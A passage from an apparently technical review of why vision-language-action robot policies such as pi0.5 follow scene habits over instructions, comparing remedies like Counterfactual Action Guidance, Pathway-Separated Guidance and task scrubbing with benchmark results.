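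The theory defines the reward, R, using a, the action the demonstrator took, but the program uses q, which it calculates from the image alone. So q can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. It can be a better summary of what the image suggests, but R doesn't directly measure what an action reveals about the instruction.

LangForce still raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% over four tasks. It scored 61.3% without the reward, so roughly half of the gain came from the special tokens and the two versions of the input. The average rose from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% in LIBERO-Goal.

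None of these tests gave a counterfactual instruction. Better grasping could also have raised the scores, especially in SimplerEnv, where each scene has an obvious task. A test with a real arm and four vegetables is more informative, because Lian and colleagues had recorded all four in the same scene, so the robot couldn't tell from the picture which one to pick. The baseline succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts and LangForce in 97. Lian and colleagues did not report how many failures involved the wrong vegetable. In another test, they asked for a red block when the robot had practised only with green, blue and yellow ones. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, the baseline in 2 and π0.5 in 7.

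Lian and colleagues also tried to measure whether LangForce preserves the uncertainty about the task in LIBERO-Goal by testing how well each network could predict the instruction from the picture. The error was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline and 9.47 for LangForce (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and they interpret the larger error as healthy uncertainty. But with ten equally likely instructions, the uncertainty is only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Errors of 8 or 9 nats per token mean that both networks had become very bad at writing out instructions, so they are weak evidence of how uncertain the task was.

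Park and colleagues tested LangForce on instructions about how to do a task, rather than which task to do. They repeated 84 failed attempts with a correction added to each instruction, such as where to grasp. With the corrections, 6.0% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 9.5% when the robot simply tried again, a difference small enough to be chance. What LangForce had learned about which task to do did not make the robot better at using advice on how to do it.

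### Counterfactual Action Guidance: exaggerating the words at run time

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy as it is and change how the robot uses its output. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), adapts STEVE-1's guidance formula to robot movements:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω · (a_cond − a_uncond)

Here a_cond is the movement the policy produces with the instruction, a_uncond is the movement it produces without it, and the weight ω scales the difference between them. At ω = 1, the robot makes the movement a_cond unchanged. The weight ω corresponds to 1 + λ in STEVE-1.

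Suppose the policy would move the gripper 10 cm left, towards the familiar object, without an instruction, and 6 cm left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 6 cm and the gripper moves 4 cm left. With ω = 3, the shift becomes 12 cm and the gripper moves 2 cm right.

CAG is cruder than guidance in Minecraft. STEVE-1 adjusts the probabilities of actions and then picks one, whereas CAG calculates a new movement, which may be one that neither version of the policy would have produced. That movement can point the gripper in a better direction, but the formula doesn't ensure that the gripper will reach an object. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω made the robot's movements less accurate. They chose 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which responded less to its instruction without guidance.

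They obtained a_uncond either by blanking out the instruction in the same policy, which needs no training, or by training a separate policy on images alone. The table shows the average results on LIBERO-CF, in percent.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| π0.5, CAG with blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 59.8 | 43.5 |
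| π0.5, CAG with image-only policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 52.2 | 36.2 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0, CAG with image-only policy | 37.3 | 10.4 | 52.0 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, CAG with image-only policy | 11.3 | 2.1 | 65.4 | 41.0 |

CAG helped all three policies, but success rates stayed low. Even with the better version of CAG, π0.5 completed the old task more often than the requested one. CAG also reduced completion of the old task more than it increased completion of the requested task. For π0.5, the old task's completion rate fell by 24.7 percentage points, while the requested task's rose by 8.5.

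Fang and colleagues also tried STEVE-1's approach of withholding the instruction from some training examples, so that one network could supply both movements. In the Spatial scenes, π0.5's contact with the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. This is probably because the correct movement is usually the same with or without the instruction when a scene has a single task, so each example without text further trains the model to act from the scene alone.

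The tests on a real arm used π0.5, fine-tuned with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and usually one demonstration of each of two others. When asked for the left one of three identical cups, the robot took the middle cup, as in most of its demonstrations, in 8 of 10 attempts. With CAG, it still did so in 7. CAG helped much more when the robot had to put a cup somewhere new, raising success from 2 to 7 attempts out of 10 for a plate and from 2 to 6 for a basket.

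Habit also affected when the robot stopped. It had practised putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked to put only the apple there, it also added the banana in 8 of 10 attempts. With CAG, it did so in 3.

Zheng and colleagues went further and took the choice of object away from the robot policy, π0.5, because it responds weakly to instructions. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, finds the object and its destination in the camera images, a conventional controller moves the arm there, and π0.5 uses its existing skills to grasp and place the object. On LIBERO tasks with changed instructions, success rose from 25.2% to 52.6%. Part of the gain may come from additional training, because they also taught π0.5 to follow descriptions of nearby movements and recover from unusual positions.

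### Adding demonstrations of other tasks

Both LangForce and CAG are meant to get more out of recordings in which the instruction was mostly unnecessary. Another approach is to add recordings in which different instructions call for different actions in the same scene, so that the instruction becomes necessary. Fang and colleagues tested this on four of the less-practised tasks with the real arm, varying the number of demonstrations and making 10 attempts at each task. The table gives totals across the four tasks.

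| Demonstrations of each new task | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each task helped much more than CAG alone, and using both worked best. With no demonstrations, all eight successes with CAG came from one task, putting the cup on the plate. In the other three tasks, either CAG had nothing useful to amplify or the robot lacked the skill.

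Recording every possible task in every scene would be expensive. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate the missing examples from recordings that already exist:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks at a moment in a recording and proposes something else the robot could have done, such as turning left towards a door instead of right into a hallway.
2. It also gives a simple command that fits the new instruction, such as "turn left".
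3. A small policy that has learned only such simple commands turns the command into a short movement.
4. The program adds the new instruction and movement to the training data as an alternative ending.

Their reasoning complements the upper limit on what words can add. If c is the simple command that describes an action, then

I(ℓ;a|o) ≥ H(c|o) − H(c|ℓ,o)

The first term is large when many different commands occur in the same scene, and the second is small when each instruction clearly implies one command. With four equally common commands and unambiguous instructions, the actions and instructions must share at least 2 bits of information. The network may still fail to learn the connection, but it will then predict the actions less well than if it had learned it.

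Glossop and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to follow 27 instructions in offices, a kitchen and a park. The augmented data roughly doubled its success rate. They then applied the method to a robot arm, generating 500,000 new instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings. The new policy and the standard one did about equally well when no other usable objects were in view. When such objects were present, the new policy succeeded about twice as often, while the standard one often wavered between possible tasks. The difference probably came from better use of the instruction, not better grasping, because it appeared only when the scene was ambiguous.

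Human judges accepted about 70% of the generated instructions, and some of the generated movements would have led to a collision. The method also creates no new images, so each alternative ending lasts only a moment and the network never learns what the scene would look like later. Even a brief ending may be enough to start the robot towards the right object, after which its ordinary skills can take over.

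Hou and Zhao had less success with full demonstrations. Training π0.5 on one new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, a gain they attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks, success rose from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when they mixed in the 40 original tasks. With 16 new tasks and no original ones, success fell from 26.2% to 6.2%. They conclude that current VLAs have fundamental difficulty with varied instructions.

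Their results don't establish that, because they trained on a single graphics card, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and tested each task 5 or 10 times. π0.5 also scores 98% on LIBERO-Goal, so a VLA can learn ten tasks in one scene with enough suitable training. The experiments do show that adding a few new tasks can have little effect when the training data has many recordings in which the scene reveals the task.

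Training text can also be too coarse. In most robot data, one sentence covers a whole demonstration, so the text doesn't reflect changes in movement. Park and colleagues rewrote the instructions to describe each part of the movement, without changing the recordings. The retrained robots moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of attempts, up from about 53%; chance would give 50%. However, they did not consistently get better at completing tasks, and they still couldn't reliably follow harder instructions, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier.

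In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) do the opposite of *CAST* by keeping the instruction the same and varying the scene, so that the words alone no longer determine the movement. For LIBERO, a program mirrors a recorded scene, replays the mirrored movement and keeps the attempts that succeed. π0.5's average success rate rose from 36% to 59% in tests where two objects had swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% in tests where the instruction had changed.

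They then gave a real arm 400 demonstrations in all. When every demonstration used one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with the object in a new place. When the same number of demonstrations covered four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when each training step also paired examples from different layouts.

The improvement was limited to what the new scenes varied. In the Spatial suite, the mirrored recordings put the destinations in new places. When Chen and colleagues asked for a different destination, the robot completed the old placement in 3 of 30 attempts, down from 29 of 30. When they asked for a different object, it still picked up the bowl, the object in every Spatial instruction it had trained on.

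## Inside a robot policy: where the instruction loses its influence (2026)

A robot arm may go to the wrong object because it is repeating the task it practised in that scene, or because it is using the instruction to recall where the named object stood in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* calls the first a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. It separates the two by rearranging objects and changing requests, then blocks connections inside π0.5 to find out how the instruction shortcut works.

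### The scene's usual place or the object's usual place

The tests use five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. During training, the requested item always stood in one of two fixed places. The team recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a "reach" if that was on the requested item.

They first swapped the positions of the requested item and another item, leaving the instruction unchanged. Five of the six policies never closed the gripper on the requested item, and in 796 of 800 attempts they closed it where that item had been. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 attempts and on the requested item in 42.

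The swap can't show whether the arm went back to do the scene's usual task or to reach the named item's training position, because both were in the same spot. The team therefore restored the original scenes and asked for a different item, using five requests for which the location of the usual task, the new item's training position and its current position were all different. The table shows where the gripper first closed. In the few remaining attempts it closed elsewhere.

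| Policy | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested item's place in training | Requested item itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA, a small, fast policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, a small, low-cost policy | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

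The top three policies mostly rely on the scene shortcut, so their behaviour is close to the pure habit p(a|o). The π policies are highly steerable, since a new instruction sends the arm to a new place, but that place is rarely where the object is. They resemble the robot that has memorised a spot on the table for each training instruction.

The comparison is slightly uneven because OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had trained only on the Object suite, where the scene always reveals the task, while the π policies had also trained on the Goal suite, where it doesn't. That can't fully explain the difference, because Fang and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had trained on all four suites, and it still went mostly for the old target.

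### Does the policy know where the object is?

Numbers called attention weights determine how much information each token in a transformer draws from every other token. The team measured how much information the tokens for an object's name drew from each patch of the camera image, before and after moving the object.

All three π policies build on PaliGemma, a vision-language model. When the wine bottle was moved, PaliGemma's attention from the words "wine bottle" shifted to the bottle's new position. The same happened in π0.5, where the share of attention on the moved bottle rose from 0% to 30%, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. Across nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the named object averaged 6.4 times its attention to a typical image patch, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times in the four other policies measured.

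This difference already existed before the policies trained on LIBERO, so it must have arisen during their earlier, more general training on robot recordings. The non-robot data in π0.5's pretraining may have preserved the model's ability to match names to objects, but the team did not test this.

π0.5 therefore seems to locate the moved object while its arm usually goes elsewhere, which is what the paper's title refers to. Attention weights alone can't show whether this information affects the movement. To find out, the team had to interfere with it.

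### Blocking one route at a time

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement through two pathways. In the first, which the paper calls the grounding pathway, the image tokens draw on the instruction, so the patches showing the butter can carry the information that butter is the target. The action tokens then draw on those patches. In the direct pathway, the action tokens draw on the instruction itself.

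The team blocked each pathway by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the camera images, the instruction or the network's parameters. If π0.5 did not use the object's location, blocking the grounding pathway would not reduce the number of reaches. Blocking the direct pathway would increase that number if the pathway was pulling the arm back to the old place.

The table gives the results of 200 attempts per row with the requested item moved.

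| Blocked pathway | Closed on the moved item | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column uses a stricter count than before. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the item where other items had stood in training, so the arm might have gone there from memory. The first column leaves those reaches out, but the last column includes all five tasks.

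Both predictions held. The few correct reaches already depended on seeing the object, and the direct pathway was preventing others. In a repeat with 250 attempts per condition, the robot reached correctly 35 times with nothing blocked, never with the grounding pathway blocked, and 71 times with the direct pathway blocked.

Another experiment suggests that the direct pathway carries something like the named item's location during training. The team moved the orange juice, then gave the image tokens the correct instruction and the action tokens the instruction for a different item. In 16 of 50 attempts, the arm went to where that other item had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens had the correct instruction or none.

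π0 made the same error for a different reason. Neither block produced a single reach for the moved item in 200 attempts, as one would expect if the network had not located it. Blocking the shortcut helps only if the policy has a better source of information to fall back on.

Blocking each pathway doesn't perfectly separate sight from memory. Instruction tokens also draw on the image, so the direct pathway may carry some visual information, and the image tokens may carry some remembered places. With both pathways blocked, the instruction couldn't affect the movement, but the arm still closed at the old place in 86 attempts. π0.5 therefore has a habit tied to the scene in addition to the instruction shortcut.

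### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

When the item was in the same place as in training, blocking the direct pathway had almost no effect, and π0.5 reached the item in 199 of 200 attempts. When the grounding pathway was blocked instead, it reached the item in 213 of 250. Moving to where the item is and moving to where it was in training are the same movement in this case, so either pathway is usually enough.

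Training therefore gives the network no reason to rely on sight as long as the item stays in the same place. Chen and colleagues' mirrored scenes gave it a reason, which may be why they helped π0.5 much more when objects had swapped places than when the instruction had changed.

### Two guidance strengths instead of one

In π0.5, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) amplifies the pulls towards the object and towards the object's old place by the same factor, because the difference it scales includes both.

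In a made-up example, the grounding pathway pushes the arm 1 unit towards the moved object and the direct pathway pushes it 3 units away, so the instruction's total effect is −2. Multiplying that effect by 1.5 gives −3, which leaves the arm further from the object, and no positive guidance strength can change the sign.

With CAG, the robot reached for the moved orange juice in 47 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but for the alphabet soup in only 5, down from 21. Most of the soup attempts ended at the butter, which was in the soup's old place. The balance between the two pathways evidently differs from object to object.

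The team's remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), gives each pathway its own strength. Like π0, π0.5 turns random numbers into a movement, here in ten steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which is the direction and amount of the adjustment. PSG compares v with the velocities it gets when it blocks each pathway:

v_g = v − v(image tokens can't draw on object names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens can't draw on the instruction)

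It then uses an adjusted velocity:

v′ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

The team set a to 5 and b to 1, which removes the direct pathway's effect and adds five times the grounding effect. In the invented example, −2 + 5 × 1 − 1 × (−3) gives 6, so the arm now heads for the object. PSG doesn't alter the command that opens and closes the gripper. It needs no further training or separate program to find the object, but each prediction takes roughly 50% longer.

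The table shows how often the policy reached the requested object and how often it completed the task, in percent.

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG (blank instruction) | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items moved, Object suite | 22.0 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 52.6 / 40.8 |
| Items moved, average of three suites | 62.6 / 31.7 | 61.1 / 29.6 | 76.5 / 44.7 |
| New request in the same scene, average of three suites | 44.6 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
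| LIBERO-CF, three of its four groups | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 18.2 |
| Original LIBERO tasks, completion only | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

PSG helped most when objects had moved, the conflict it was designed for. When the instruction changed instead, its advantage over CAG was small, and on LIBERO-CF the two completed almost the same share of tasks.

The team chose a and b using some of the same starting positions as the tests. On the moved-item attempts where neither the task nor the starting position had been used to choose a and b, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. All the tests were in simulation.

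PSG's effect varied widely between items in the Object suite. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but for the ketchup, salad dressing, barbecue sauce and tomato sauce together, PSG produced one reach in 200 attempts. In π0.5, the name "BBQ sauce" draws hardly more attention to that bottle than other names do, so PSG has little grounding to amplify. PSG also barely helped π0, which reached moved items in 6 of 500 attempts.

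Jiang and colleagues also use the barbecue sauce in an example, which they describe as representative. They show that when the request changes from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce. But π0.5 has particular trouble locating the barbecue sauce, so the example may be weak evidence about the other items.

Distance also limits PSG. When objects in the Goal suite were moved by more than 30 cm, PSG raised the rate of reaching them from 24% to 50%. Replacing the grounding effect with a push in the object's true direction raised that rate to 81%. The network's own signal was therefore useful, but often too weak or imprecise to move the arm that far.

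### Visual cues enter early

Scene shortcuts are also visible in the network's internal representations. Jiang and colleagues compared how π0.5 represented instructions before and after it trained on LIBERO. Before training, instructions that named the same object had similar representations. After training, the middle layers grouped instructions mainly by scene, although the object's name was still recoverable. The researchers don't claim that this change caused the failures.

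Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, traced how a visual cue comes to determine the movement. They trained several policies on two LIBERO tasks about picking up a bowl, each shown from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles, so that the camera angle matched one task and the instruction matched the other. The shortcut rate is the share of these swapped attempts in which the arm goes for the bowl that matches the camera angle.

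When the difference in angle was largest, the shortcut rate was 99% for π0 and 100% for π0.5, but 0% for SmolVLA. All three learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether a policy took the shortcut.

The researchers then replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA. An earlier version of its usual model gave a shortcut rate of 45%, though this varied widely between training runs. Of the replacements, PaliGemma made the policy most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the models they tried, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. SmolVLA is also much smaller than π0 and π0.5. Among these few models, then, neither size nor general ability predicted which policies would follow the instruction.

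Pretraining on other robot tasks also mattered. In another test, where the background colour revealed the task, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, while a version without robot pretraining had a rate of 100%.

### The action margin

Counting shortcuts requires many attempts with the robot or simulator. Gerigk and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the first image of each recording. They take the network's internal state just before it outputs a movement and average it over the action tokens, which gives a list of numbers h. They also calculate the average state for each of the two training combinations of instruction and camera angle. For a swapped combination, c_task is the average for the training combination with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the one with the same camera angle. The action margin is

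m = (distance from h to c_task − distance from h to c_cue) / distance from c_task to c_cue

The margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the network's state, h, is closer to its state for the task suggested by the camera angle (c_cue), and negative when h is closer to its state for the requested task (c_task). For example, if h is 8 units from c_task and 2 from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, the margin is 0.6.

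Across seven models and three sizes of angle change, the ranking by action margin closely matched the ranking by shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match). Action margin can compare policies with few resources, but it can only test for cues the experimenter already suspects.

The researchers also used the margin to find the layers where the cue influences the policy. They blocked the action tokens' access to the image, the instruction or one another, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, information from the image moved the network's state towards the task suggested by the camera angle. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction moved it back in later layers. In the policies prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

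### Making the task harder to read from the picture

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, makes the visual cue less convenient during training. It adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action is the usual imitation loss, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets how much that error counts. The classifier learns to reduce its error. When the training signal passes from the classifier back to the image network, the program reverses its sign, so the image network learns to increase the same error. As the classifier finds new signs of the task, the image network keeps altering them. The instruction stays the same throughout, which makes it a more dependable guide to the task.

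The table shows results for the two LIBERO tasks with the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Success with swapped angles | Shortcut rate | Success with the training angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA, a small policy related to OpenVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |

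π0.5 improved in two of three training runs, and in the third its shortcut rate remained around 90%. It also became worse at the tasks as it had practised them.

Task scrubbing also worked on a real robot. SmolVLA had to put a cup on the left or right target. During training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both revealed the correct target. When these cues were reversed, task scrubbing raised success from 47.5% to 92.5% and lowered the shortcut rate from 27.5% to 0%. These figures come from one training run and 40 attempts.

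Scrubbing changed how much the policy relied on the image features, but it did not erase the cue from them. A new classifier, trained after the policy had finished learning, could still identify the task from those features.

Reducing the action tokens' attention to the image was less effective. Gerigk and colleagues tried this with a penalty during training. The penalty made the network's internal state respond much more to the instruction than to the camera angle, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of attempts and π0.5 in 79%. Neither the amount of attention nor the internal state's response reliably predicts what the arm will do.

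Task scrubbing requires task labels, and the best w differs between policies. The researchers chose w partly by how well each value worked with the swapped cues, which a developer who doesn't know the cue could not do. They also tested only pairs of tasks. With many tasks, the robot needs to know some of the visual differences between them, and it is unclear how scrubbing would affect those.

### Why the studies disagree about the same policies

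SmolVLA went to the scene's usual place in 83.5% of attempts in one study but had a shortcut rate of 0% in the other. The 0% is weak evidence that it follows instructions, because it succeeded in only 10% of those attempts and mostly failed without going for the wrong bowl. On the real robot, adding the towel raised its shortcut rate from 0% to 27.5%, so visual cues can influence it.

The studies also used different cues. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used the arrangement of objects, which a robot must consider to do its work. Gerigk and colleagues used the camera angle, which doesn't affect which bowl the user wants. A policy could learn to ignore the angle and still associate an arrangement with a task.

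The results for π0.5 vary even more.

| Test | What changed | What π0.5 mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, LIBERO-CF | The request, often for a background or unfamiliar object | Touched the old target (65.6%) |
| Jiang and colleagues | The request, for each other object in the scene in turn | Went for the old target (86.5%) |
| *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, new request | The request, for items chosen to separate three places | Went to the requested item's training place (78.5%) |
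| *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved item | The requested item's position | Went to the item's training place (60.5%) |
| Gerigk and colleagues | The pairing of camera angle and request | Did the task that matched the angle (100%) |

In LIBERO-CF, many of the requested objects had never been a target in training. For those objects, the policy has no remembered location to link to the instruction, so the scene's usual task is the most familiar option. This explanation fits the ramekin, a small dish that π0.5 reached once in 250 attempts in the *Seeing Is Not Reaching* run of the benchmark. It fits the cookie box less well. The cookie box had also been a background object, but π0.5 reached it in 4% to 100% of attempts, depending on the scene.

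The results from Jiang and colleagues are harder to explain. The Object suite has only two training places, so the old target often stands where the newly requested item stood in training. An arm that went to that place from memory would pick up the old target and appear to be following the scene. Unlike the five requests in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, those from Jiang and colleagues do not rule out this coincidence.

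But if the items are split about evenly between the two places, the coincidence would account for only about half of the attempts, not 86.5%. In the other half, an arm acting from memory should often have gone for a third object, but by Jiang and colleagues' figures that happened in at most 0.5% of attempts. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that π0.5 reached the requested item in 13.0% of attempts on a broader set of changed requests in the Object suite, the same share that Jiang and colleagues found. Where it goes the rest of the time remains unsettled. Running the same copy of π0.5 on every combination of scene and request, and recording all three places, would show whether the choice of requests explains the difference.

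Training probably explains why π0.5 depended so heavily on the scene in Gerigk and colleagues' test. They fine-tuned it on two tasks that could be distinguished perfectly by camera angle. The released version used in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* had trained on all four LIBERO suites, including Goal, whose tasks require the instruction.

Gerigk and colleagues' tests also can't detect an instruction shortcut. In the cup task, for example, the targets stayed on the left and right, so a robot that had memorised one movement for each sentence would pass. Task scrubbing makes a policy depend more on the words, but the policy can use them to pick a remembered place as easily as to find the object in view. Moving the targets after scrubbing would show which the policy had learned.
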